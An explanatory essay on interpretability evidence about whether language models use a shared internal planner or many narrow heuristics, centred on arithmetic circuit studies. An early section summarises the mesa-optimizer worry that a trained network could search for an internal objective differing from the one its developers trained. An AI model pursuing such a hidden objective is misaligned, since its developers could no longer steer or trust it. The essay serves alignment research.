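# Bag-of-heuristics evidence against unified internal planners in language models

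## What a shared planner and a bag of heuristics are

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can also add numbers, give directions, play board games and write working programs, though nobody designed the mechanisms it uses to do so. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have examined some of these mechanisms. On several tasks, they reported finding a large collection of narrow rules rather than the general method one might expect. These findings bear on an older hypothesis that a network trained on prediction may come to contain a single planning procedure that can serve many different goals. Whether they count against that hypothesis depends largely on what a shared planner and a bag of heuristics are.

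Suppose two taxi drivers each have to get from a station to a hospital. The first keeps a map of the city in mind and compares possible routes by where they lead and how long they take. This driver uses the same method for any destination, and if a bridge closes, crosses it off the map and compares again. The second knows several thousand local rules, such as turning left at a particular junction for anything to the north, staying on the embankment near the river, and preferring the ring road for hospitals. Most of the rules are usually right. Several apply at any junction, and the driver takes the turn they favour on balance. The two drivers may take identical routes on ordinary trips.

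The first driver is using a **shared planner**: one internal procedure, reused across tasks, that takes a goal and a situation as inputs and selects actions by comparing their consequences. It needs a model of the situation (the map), a step that searches through possible actions or evaluates them, and a **goal parameter**, the internal variable that tells the planner what to aim for, so that changing it alone redirects behaviour. As a formula:

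$$\pi(s, g) = \arg\max_{a} \; U\big(M(s, a),\, g\big)$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is a candidate action or a whole plan, *M*(*s*, *a*) is the predicted result, and *U* measures how well that result meets the goal *g*. Only *g* and the starting point change between a trip to the hospital and a trip to the airport. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described human planning the same way, as a module that takes a model of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. A planner can also be reused within one problem. johnswentworth (2022) pointed out in *What's General-Purpose Search* that a route-finder looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself on the stretch from Los Angeles to Sacramento, changing only the end point.

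An earlier post by the same writer, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, based a safety proposal on the goal parameter. The proposal was to find the search process inside a trained model, find the model's own concept of what people want, and write that concept into the search as its target. Commenters doubted that the goal could be separated so cleanly from the rest of the model. The chess program Stockfish combines search with a lot of specialised knowledge about which positions win, and anyone who wanted it to collect pawns instead would have to discard much of that knowledge. johnswentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and barely on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps with any destination on a map. Both points seem right, and together they make the goal parameter a matter of degree, since a real planner could lose some of its skill when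 its goal changes.

The second driver's rules are heuristics. A **heuristic** is a simple rule that fires on a narrow pattern of inputs and pushes the output towards answers that usually fit that pattern. A **bag of heuristics** is a mechanism that reaches its answer by adding up many such rules, with no single procedure behind them:

$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \sum_i h_i(x)\, w_i(y)$$

The term *h*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly rule *i* fires on the input *x*, and *w*ᵢ(*y*) is how strongly it pushes towards the candidate answer *y*. The model picks the candidate with the highest total. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) described arithmetic in language models this way. When Llama3-8B completes 226 − 68, one component fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it pushes towards the numbers in that range. Other components respond to other patterns,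 such as an even first number. Each push is small, but together they give 158 the highest total.

The words "no single procedure behind them" are essential to that definition. A forum post that argues for the bag as a general picture of neural networks, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, counts any simple Boolean, arithmetic or lookup step as a heuristic. It concedes that a search process could itself consist of heuristics, and that almost anything would fit the description if the bag were unlimited. Under a definition that loose, the bag and the planner are compatible.

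### Where the planner hypothesis comes from

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching that led to a cap that keeps water in a bottle. They said much the same of image classifiers, which generally don't search, although training has tuned them to make few errors. But training could also produce a network that does search, which they called a mesa-optimizer. They worried that its internal objective might differ from the one its developers had trained it on.

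On this definition, two systems with identical behaviour can differ in whether they optimize. In related work on inferring people's preferences from their actions, Mindermann and Armstrong proved that a policy cannot be uniquely decomposed into a planning algorithm and a reward function. For example, a driver who never reaches the hospital may be trying to get there and planning badly, or trying to avoid it and planning well. These limits of behavioural evidence are a large part of why the debate turned to evidence from inside the networks.

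A further argument applies to models trained on prediction. People wrote the text, and people pursue goals, so a network that predicts them well has to work out what someone with a given goal would do next. Hubinger and his co-authors suggested in 2019 that a system able to reason about other people's optimization could probably reuse that machinery to optimize for itself. If so, a language model could use one planner for a chess player's goal on one page and a defence lawyer's on the next, instead of learning a separate mechanism for each. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists "a loose collection of heuristics" among the things a language model might be, but rules it out for models that generalise to other cognitive tasks at a human level or above, because predicting agents like humans "should require some degree of optimization".

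That argument gives a reason to expect optimization somewhere in a very capable model. It does not settle whether one procedure serves every character the model predicts or whether each kind of problem gets its own, which depends on what training favours. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records Shah's view that an objective function plus a world model is probably a poor way to model future AI systems. Optimization is also notoriously difficult to define, as Evan Hubinger told AXRP in 2021, and the forum post *Searching for Search* says that "we don't even know what 'search' is" beyond the textbook examples.

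### Memorisation, heuristics, algorithms and search

A network that gives correct directions might have memorised a separate answer for every pair of start and destination in its training data. It might instead add up heuristics, or run a task-specific **algorithm**, a fixed sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input of one kind. In a city laid out as a perfect grid, the algorithm could be to drive along your street until you reach the destination's avenue, then turn and drive to the door. Or the network might search, trying out routes on an internal map and keeping the best.

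The grid-city algorithm takes any destination as input but never compares consequences, so accepting a goal does not make a mechanism a planner. A lookup table with one row for each combination of situation and goal also accepts goals and can be written as π(*s*, *g*), but it does no planning.

Ruling out one of these mechanisms therefore seldom establishes another. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic by a robust algorithm or from memory, and concluded that they do neither and instead use a bag of heuristics. If they had found the column addition taught in school, they would have ruled out a bag of heuristics for arithmetic, but the case for a shared planner would have been no stronger, because column addition doesn't involve comparing consequences. Conversely, finding that a network uses rules on a task that doesn't require planning shows how it does that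 task, but gives little evidence about the rest of the network. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, as Hubinger and colleagues observed, so training need not produce an optimizer for that game. A network that plays tic-tac-toe by rules might still search when it plays chess.

### Transformers and the tools for studying them

The language models in these studies are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and turns each one into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a mid-sized model. Every layer adds something to the vector, so the vector acts as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, write each layer's step as a sum of three parts:

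$$r_{\ell}(t) = r_{\ell-1}(t) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(t) + \sum_{j} \text{head}_{\ell,j}(t)$$

Here *r* is the running total at token *t*. Layer *ℓ* adds the outputs of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and its attention heads, indexed by *j*, to the total from the layer below. An attention head copies information from some of the tokens so far to the current one. An MLP works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of **neurons**. Each neuron has an input pattern that activates it and an output vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

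An MLP's output is a sum of neuron outputs, each weighted by its activity, which is the same form as the formula for a bag of heuristics. Every MLP has this form, whatever it computes, so the sum alone is no evidence that a network lacks a unified procedure. The architecture also limits planning because information only moves up through the layers, and reading a result from an earlier token uses up a layer. Any search the model carries out before producing a token therefore has to fit into a fixed number of steps, unless the model writes intermediate results into its text and reads them back.

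A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the model's position on a map, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, though counting needs no plan.

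To find out what the model uses, researchers interfere with it. In **patching**, they replace part of the network's activity with activity from another input. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from the first answer towards the second. **Ablation**, a cruder method, sets components to zero or to their average activity to see what is lost. Researchers can use these methods to isolate a **circuit**, a subset of components that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on one task.

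A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so many studies first re-express the network's activity in terms of features. A **feature** is a direction or component of that activity taken to stand for one concept, such as *accountant*. A **sparse dictionary** is an auxiliary model that expresses the activity at one point in the network as a few active features out of many thousands. One type, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activity it receives. Another, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input, so that researchers can trace how one feature affects the next. With both types, the features depend partly on the researcher's choice of method, so a study may find a **decomposition artifact**, which is apparent structure produced by the way an analyst divides a network into parts.

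### What each hypothesis predicts

All four mechanisms can give the same answers on familiar inputs. They differ in what the network reuses, where it fails, and how it responds when someone changes its internals.

| Mechanism | Reuse | Failures | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | None beyond the stored cases | Almost any input absent from training | Deleting one entry loses one case |
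| Bag of heuristics | Rules serve whatever inputs match their pattern; unrelated tasks use mostly different rules | Scattered errors where rules are missing, weak or in conflict | Deleting one rule does modest damage, mainly on inputs that match it; no single variable redirects the whole |
| Task-specific algorithm | One procedure for all inputs of a task, with no role in other tasks | Systematic errors that trace to one faulty step | Changing an intermediate value, such as a carried digit, changes the answer predictably |
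| Shared planner | The same search step serves many tasks and goals | Errors that trace to a wrong map, a wrong goal or too short a search | Changing the goal parameter redirects behaviour competently; damaging the search step harms many tasks at once |

Overlap between circuits for different tasks would be evidence of a shared planner if the circuits reused components that compare outcomes. Overlap in attention heads that copy tokens between positions is weak evidence, because those heads will appear in almost every circuit even if the model has no planner.

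Road closures are a good way to test how a navigator fails, and researchers have tried them on models trained on Manhattan taxi rides. A planner with a correct map finds another route, while a driver following local rules may have no rule for the street where the detour leads. But the cause of a failure can be hard to identify. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through small text mazes to a goal square. In some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. A stray rule about keys could produce this behaviour, and a planner whose goal gave keys some value could produce much the same.

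Interventions can separate such cases, and the cleanest would change only the goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues did something close to this with a model that writes code. They took the model's internal encoding of its next sub-task in a Python program, such as checking a list for palindromes, and transplanted it into a C++ context, where the model usually carried out the same operation in C++. The encoding therefore behaves like a goal parameter in one respect, since changing it changes which operation the model carries out, and the model adapts that operation to the new setting. But a mechanism that only translates instructions into code would also pass this test. A shared planner would have to compare the outcomes of different actions as well, using components that it also uses for other tasks.

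## Why training might produce one planner or many rules

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its prediction error, and either a shared planner or a bag of heuristics could reduce it. Some theoretical arguments favour the planner and others favour the heuristics. Most of these arguments are older than the relevant experiments, and several depend on assumptions that are only partly true.

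### The length of the description

A network that plays chess, plans journeys and drafts contracts by rules needs a separate list of rules for each. A shared planner needs only one search step for all of them, plus a model and a goal for each. Say that the search step takes *K* bits to describe, the rules for an average task take *r* bits, and the model and goal for an average task take *m* bits. Over *n* tasks, the planner has the shorter description when

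$$K + nm < nr, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > \frac{K}{r - m} \quad (r > m).$$

Suppose the search step takes 10,000 bits and is shared across tasks, while each task needs either 600 bits of rules or 400 bits for a model and goal. The planner is then shorter once there are more than 50 tasks. If the rules take no more room than the model and goal, the planner is never shorter. So having many tasks isn't enough, and an accurate model must also be more compact than a list of good responses. This is true of chess, because the rules of the game fit on a page and a list of good moves for every position would be too long to store. It isn't true of completing an idiom or naming a capital city, and a lot of text prediction is probably closer to those tasks.

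The argument also depends on training favouring short descriptions. The usual loss measures prediction error, not description length, so any such bias has to come from the network's limited capacity or from gradient descent. A short description can also be very slow to run. A search over six steps with ten possible actions at each must compare a million sequences, even if its code is only a few lines long. A list of rules may be far longer, but the rules can all run at once.

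### A fixed number of layers

Running time matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The board game Othello illustrates the kind of program this limit rules out. A player who places a disc flips every line of enemy discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Suppose Black opens at D3, which flips White's disc on D4. White replies at C3 and flips D4 back, then Black plays C4 and flips it again. A person following the game updates a mental board after each move. A program can do the same with one small component, a flip calculator, that takes the current board and the new move and returns the next board.

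A transformer that receives the game as a list of moves can't reuse a component in this way. If the flip calculator is in layer 4, it needs the board as it stood after D3 to work out what White's move at C3 flips. Layer 4 produces that board at the D3 token, but layer 4 at the C3 token can't use it, because it receives only the outputs of layer 3 and below. A second copy of the calculator in layer 5 could use the board, and a third copy in layer 6 could then handle C4. An eight-layer model runs out of layers after a few moves, while a game can last 60.

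The board that the model reads from earlier tokens must therefore be only partly worked out. The model could compute the top half of the board first and the bottom half later, but this would waste layers whenever play stayed in one half. Using rules that are usually right is more practical. For example, a disc just placed on one square is evidence about who owns the occupied squares next to it, even without the exact board from the move before. Later layers can correct the mistakes. The best-studied Othello network appears to work roughly this way.

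The fixed number of layers also weakens the argument from description length. Othello's rule for flipping discs fits in one sentence, but a network that applies it everywhere in a single pass has to repeat the check for every square and direction. If separate neurons do the checking, the short rule becomes a long list in the weights, and it isn't obvious that a more general version would be any shorter.

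Evidence from very shallow networks suggests that models can accomplish a lot with estimates made in parallel. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that Othello models with a single layer and a single attention head could play, and that a linear probe could read information about the board from their activations. One layer is too shallow to replay a game move by move. The layers of deep networks may also work more like a bag of heuristics than a step-by-step search. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, argues that transformer layers reduce error mainly by ensemble averaging, which means combining many rough estimates so that their errors partly cancel.

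Nobody has proved that eight layers cannot hold a compact Othello algorithm, and failing to think of one is fairly weak evidence that none exists. The argument also applies only to long chains of steps that depend on each other. Comparing five candidate moves by their immediate results takes few sequential steps, and a transformer could evaluate the moves in parallel. A model that writes out the board after each move can also read it back from the bottom layer, which allows the flip calculator to work.

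### Computing an answer or recalling one

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes the choice in terms borrowed from statistics. A direct optimiser works out a good action at the moment it needs one, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of possible moves. A shared planner is a direct optimiser. An amortised optimiser instead learns from many solved problems a function that goes straight from the situation *s* and the goal *g* to an action:

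$$a = f_{\phi}(s, g)$$

Training chooses the parameters *φ* so that *f* reproduces the solutions in the data as closely as possible. This takes a lot of computation up front, but each later use takes little. Amos (2022), in a tutorial on these methods, says they can be many orders of magnitude faster when people repeatedly solve similar problems, because the learned function exploits the structure those problems share.

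With enough computing power, a tree search can play chess well from the rules alone, whereas Millidge reckons that an amortised player would have to see millions of games. The amortised player can also play badly in unfamiliar positions if its learned function doesn't generalise to them. Practical systems often combine the two approaches. In the Go program AlphaGo, a learned policy suggests promising moves and a learned value function evaluates positions, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. People seem to do something similar, acting from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy for it. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a hybrid too, but mostly amortised.

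Almost all of today's neural networks come from amortised training, including language models that learn to predict text. These networks might still contain a planner, because a function that has to reproduce a planner's answers might do so by planning. Millidge raises this possibility but treats the architecture as the main obstacle, since tree search needs iteration and branching, and a single pass through a transformer is short and has no loops. As a possible exception, the essay notes that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their prompt, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally.

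An amortised method isn't always a bag of rules, either. A learned formula that gives the right launch angle for a target at any distance is amortised, but it is one general rule, not many narrow ones. Like the grid-city algorithm, it isn't a planner.

Reinforcement learning in its common "model-free" form is also amortised, even though it may look more likely to produce a planner. The model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned reward, but the reward only updates the policy and plays no part when the policy acts. Planning is more plausible when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Millidge distinguishes optimisation inside one forward pass from optimisation spread across several, with the written tokens carrying information from one to the next, and describes chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in writing) as a way to elicit basic planning.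 Reinforcement learning on long written solutions could greatly strengthen this search across passes while leaving the computation behind each token as amortised as before.

### The order of learning

A network gains more from learning a common pattern than a rare one, so one would expect it to learn common patterns first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's error falls as the model grows. They supposed that networks learn in discrete units called quanta, each of them a fact, a skill or an algorithm, and that a well-trained network acquires the most useful ones first. Let the *k*-th quantum help on a fraction *p*ₖ of the data. If these fractions follow a power law, and each quantum reduces the error by the same amount where it applies, then a network with the first *n*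 quanta has a remaining error of

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}, \qquad p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Total error then falls smoothly, even though the network acquires each quantum in a jump. Michaud and colleagues produced this pattern with 500 artificial subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string included an odd number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent.

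Real language models fitted the theory less neatly. In Pythia, a family of open models, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at just one. The researchers also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by how similarly they depended on the model's weights. Some groups matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. The method's uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this is weak support for the theory. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

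The 2023 model orders quanta only by how often they are used, so it could favor either a bag of heuristics or a shared planner. A network would learn common, narrow patterns early. A shared planner could also be a quantum, and because its frequency would be the sum over all the tasks that used it, the network might learn it early too. But a planner is hard to learn, and the model doesn't take difficulty into account.

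*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also questions the timing. The time taken to learn a task is inversely proportional to its frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, where the size of each step follows the size of the gradient. In the paper's rival Domino model, a network learns tasks at a roughly steady rate, which the paper describes as a better match for published scaling laws. Michaud and colleagues trained their toy networks with a different optimiser, Adam, and the networks still learned common subtasks first, so that order may not depend on the inverse relationship.

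Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to the account. They rank a computation *q* that the network has not yet learned by

$$\omega_q(I) = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q(I)},$$

where *p* is the share of examples that need it and *κ* is how hard it is to learn given *I*, the set of computations the network already has. Their example is *x*⁸, which is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number, since squaring three times gives the answer. A planner would likewise become easier to learn once the network had accurate models of situations and ways to represent goals.

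One experiment tested whether networks share calculations between tasks or learn a shortcut for each, using small logic tasks arranged in a tree. Each "child" task combined its parent's answer with a new calculation. When questions about the children were 1.1 times as common as questions about the parents, the networks learned the parents first and built on them. When they were 5 times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, and their losses followed the pattern expected of shortcuts that bypass the parent. The functions to learn were identical in both cases, so the difference came from the mix of data. This is the most direct test of the question here, though the networks were small and there were only three runs per setting.

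In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer to spell out numbers in English, and it got 84.9% of test cases right. They then trained the same architecture to also match the intermediate results of a model they had built from a hand-written program. Accuracy rose to 94.7% overall, and from 61.7% to 89.0% on numbers with gaps of zeros, even though the extra model wasn't used in the test. The transformer could evidently represent a more general procedure than the one it learned from ordinary training.

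Evidence from actual language models is less specific. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models reached 80% accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81, though the agreement dropped substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score. Models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, and before at least one part in the other 22.

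Models would tend to learn the tasks in that order if they build skills from shared parts. But a combined task is also harder, so it would tend to come later even if the model learned it from scratch. The 22 exceptions suggest that models sometimes find a way to do a combined task without one of its parts, unless the separate test for that part was harder than it looked. None of the tasks required a search, so the results are not direct evidence about planners.

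A planner may also be hard to learn because half of one may be useless. If training kept only changes that improved the answers straight away, it might never assemble the parts. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) suggests that this worry is overstated. Its models gradually formed internal features for a task while their performance stayed poor, then mastered the task suddenly. The parts of a planner could form in a similar way, in which case a model that can't yet plan may be closer to planning than its scores suggest.

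### Small, large and reinforcement-trained models

The table gives what each argument would lead one to expect.

| Argument | Small models | Large models | Models trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Strong pressure to share machinery, but fewer tasks to share it between | More tasks favour a planner; more room for rules reduces the pressure | A planner, if training covers many goals in situations that the model can represent compactly |
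| Fixed depth | Parallel rules, and very little search | Short searches fit in one pass; long ones still don't | Long searches in written reasoning, short ones at most behind each token |
| Amortisation | Rough answers to common problems | Better answers to more problems, with search useful mainly where these fail | A better learned policy, plus planning in the text |
| Order of learning | Common patterns and simple skills | Rarer skills, some built on shared parts and some learned as shortcuts | Whatever the training tasks need often, possibly including search |

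The arguments from description length and fixed depth conflict most clearly. A small network benefits most from one compact procedure but has the fewest layers to run it in. A larger network usually has more layers for a search and more room for rules that make the search unnecessary, so we can't tell from model size alone which mechanism to expect. Finding rules in a small network is weak evidence about large networks, because every argument except description length already leads us to expect rules in small ones.

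The arguments about amortisation and learning order also imply that what a network learns first affects whether it later develops a planner. Once rules handle the common cases, a planner can reduce the error only on the remaining ones, so the training signal for developing one is weaker. Training on unusual situations where the rules fail would restore that signal. Even then, the network might keep the rules and use them to propose actions for a short search to choose between, much as AlphaGo uses its learned policy. A study that examined only the part of such a network that proposes actions would find a bag of heuristics and miss the search.

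## Arithmetic studied neuron by neuron

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* popularized the phrase "bag of heuristics" in work on language models, and other writers soon applied it more widely. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) lists arithmetic among several abilities that probably depend on large collections of rules. Arithmetic is a good test case because schools teach a compact algorithm for it, so researchers know what one general procedure could look like.

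### From the whole model to 200 neurons a layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens: a number from 0 to 300, an operator (+, −, × or ÷), another such number and an equals sign. The answer also had to be a single token, which in the Llama models covers numbers up to about 1,000, so the model had to produce every digit at once without writing down intermediate steps. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. Pythia got only 4% of subtractions right. The researchers used only problems that the model solved when they searched for a circuit.

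Patching each attention head and MLP in turn showed that few heads mattered. In Llama3-8B, three separate heads copy the first number, the second number and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the upper half of the model then process the combined information. Probes could reliably recover the right answer only at the equals sign, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

To check that the circuit was sufficient, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activity and calculated its faithfulness:

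$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

*NL* is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. This measure is more forgiving than accuracy, since a circuit that computed 226 − 68 and gave 157 a logit of 20 and the correct answer, 158, a logit of 19 would be wrong but still have an *NL* of 0.95. At this stage the circuit contained every MLP, so it left out only attention heads.

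The researchers then patched individual neurons. Keeping the 200 most important ones in each upper layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness, which came to 3,200 neurons per operator in Llama3-8B. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, so neurons are a reasonable unit for this kind of analysis.

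### The rules for 226 − 68

For each neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity for every pair of numbers and checked which answers its output vector promotes. Many of the plots had clear patterns. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active along a diagonal band of its plot, where the result is between 150 and 180. Another neuron fires when the result ends in 8. A third fires when the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 when divided by 50, as 68 does. Neurons like the third, which respond to only one of the two numbers, often promote no particular answer and seem to supply information that later neurons use.

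The rules about the range and the last digit leave 158, 168 and 178 as candidates, so other rules are needed to narrow them down. A neuron for results with a 5 in the tens place would single out 158, and the study gives an example of one for addition.

The researchers used a program to match neurons to rules. They defined families of rules based on ranges, remainders, digit patterns and equal operands, plus small sets of unrelated results for division. For a rule that fitted *k* problems, the program took the *k* problems on which a neuron was most active, or on which it contributed most to the right answer, and checked how many of them fitted the rule. If at least 60% did, the neuron counted as implementing the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons implemented at least one rule.

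The test is stricter for some rules than for others. About a tenth of problems have a second number ending in 8, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by roughly 10%, which makes 60% a strong match. But half of all problems have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50% on that rule. The researchers set the threshold by estimating false matches by hand. They acknowledged that the categories reflect patterns people recognise, and could see no clear pattern in the neurons that did not match.

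Another difficulty is that rules about the result describe when a neuron fires but don't explain how the model does the subtraction. A neuron can fire when the answer to 226 − 68 ends in 8 only if another part of the model has already worked out the last digit or the neuron works it out itself. A rule that the result falls within a certain range is easier to explain. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it could subtract one number from the other directly if the model represents their sizes in a suitable form.

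### Deleting the rules

Labels alone don't show that the model uses these neurons, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In one, they set every neuron matching a given rule to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't. The table gives Llama3-8B's mean accuracy after this ablation.

| Operator | Problems that fit the deleted rule | Other problems |
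|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The researchers reported that accuracy on problems that fit the deleted rule fell by an average of 29 points, from a starting accuracy of 95%. They gave two reasons why the drop wasn't larger. Some neurons don't fire on every problem that fits their rule, and each problem triggers several rules, so the others still support the right answer. The damage was also less specific for some operators than for others. In multiplication, accuracy was only 9 points lower on problems that fit the deleted rule than on the rest.

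In the other experiment, the researchers took a single problem, listed all the rules it should trigger, deleted the neurons that best matched those rules, and checked whether the answer changed. Accuracy fell much further than when they deleted the same number of neurons from rules the problem didn't trigger. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested.

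The researchers also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong to see why it makes mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which suggests that missing rules did not cause the errors. Together, those neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly than on the problems it got right, and the researchers attributed the errors to this. That explanation is plausible, but the difference was small, and the comparison did not measure how strongly the rules promoted other answers, which also affects the model's output.

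### What the ablations establish

The ablations are good evidence that these neurons matter for these problems. They are also evidence against the model using a table of memorised sums, because each deletion made it worse at many sums that share a pattern. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues also called the existence of another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely", but the ablations give much weaker support for that claim.

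A pocket calculator's display forms each digit from a set of seven bars. The lower-left bar, for example, lights up for 0, 2, 6 and 8. Someone who studied the bars one at a time would find a simple rule for each, and cutting the wire to one bar would spoil only the digits that use it. Both ablation experiments would succeed on this display, even though the chip behind it runs a single algorithm.

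The probes found no readable answer in the lower half of Llama3-8B, so the upper layers must do more than output an answer computed earlier. They could still calculate the answer first and output it afterwards. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained similar probes on the same model. Their probes passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at layer 29. Several of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues give as examples of heuristics are in layers 29 to 31. Deleting either a neuron that calculates the answer or one that outputs it would lower accuracy, and an analysis that pools sixteen layers into one unordered bag can't separate the two. A better test would change an intermediate quantity and check whether all the later heuristics change with it.

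Naganna and colleagues looked for the neurons important for solving arithmetic problems in three Llama-3 models, with the problems written in symbols, Python code or words. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in Python and 65% in words, but many of its most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction problems. The same difficulty of interpretation arises here, because these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activity may just copy the answer, however the model arrived at it.

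The overlap between formats shows that a model can reuse the same rules in different contexts, so reuse alone is poor evidence of a unified procedure such as a shared planner. Important neurons also overlapped between operators: on average, 54% of the neurons that mattered to either operator in a pair mattered to both.

Naganna and colleagues also checked whether shared neurons kept their labels when the format changed. On average, only 31% of those in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, though partial agreement was much higher. A neuron's label therefore depends somewhat on the prompts used to assign it. It also depends on the categories researchers use. For example, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, grouped 28 addition neurons in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B by the period of the Fourier feature each helps compute.

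### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suspected that a model works out the units, tens and hundreds separately, even when it reads 347 as one token. They looked for this structure by giving models three-digit additions and subtractions with no carrying, and scoring each neuron by how well its activity distinguished the possible pairs of digits in one place. For example, a neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 may belong to the units circuit, because both problems add 7 and 1 in the units place.

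They tested these circuits by swapping activity between problems. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units circuit controls only the last digit, copying its activity from the second problem into the first should change 578 to 573. The table gives the share of 200 problems in which a swap produced exactly the intended answer.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
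| Llama3-8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama3-70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama3-70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These success rates are respectable for such a precise prediction, though most swaps failed in the largest model. The swaps also had unintended effects. In Llama3-8B, swapping the hundreds circuit during addition raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%. But the probability of the original answer fell by 77 percentage points, and only about 52 of those points went to numbers made of digits from the two correct answers. The other 25 went elsewhere, so the swap partly disrupted the calculation.

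On average, 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama3-8B belonged to one of the digit circuits for addition, compared with 1.5% in the earlier study. Much of that gap may come from the selection method. Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues chose them by the information in their activity. A neuron can carry that information without having much effect on the answer.

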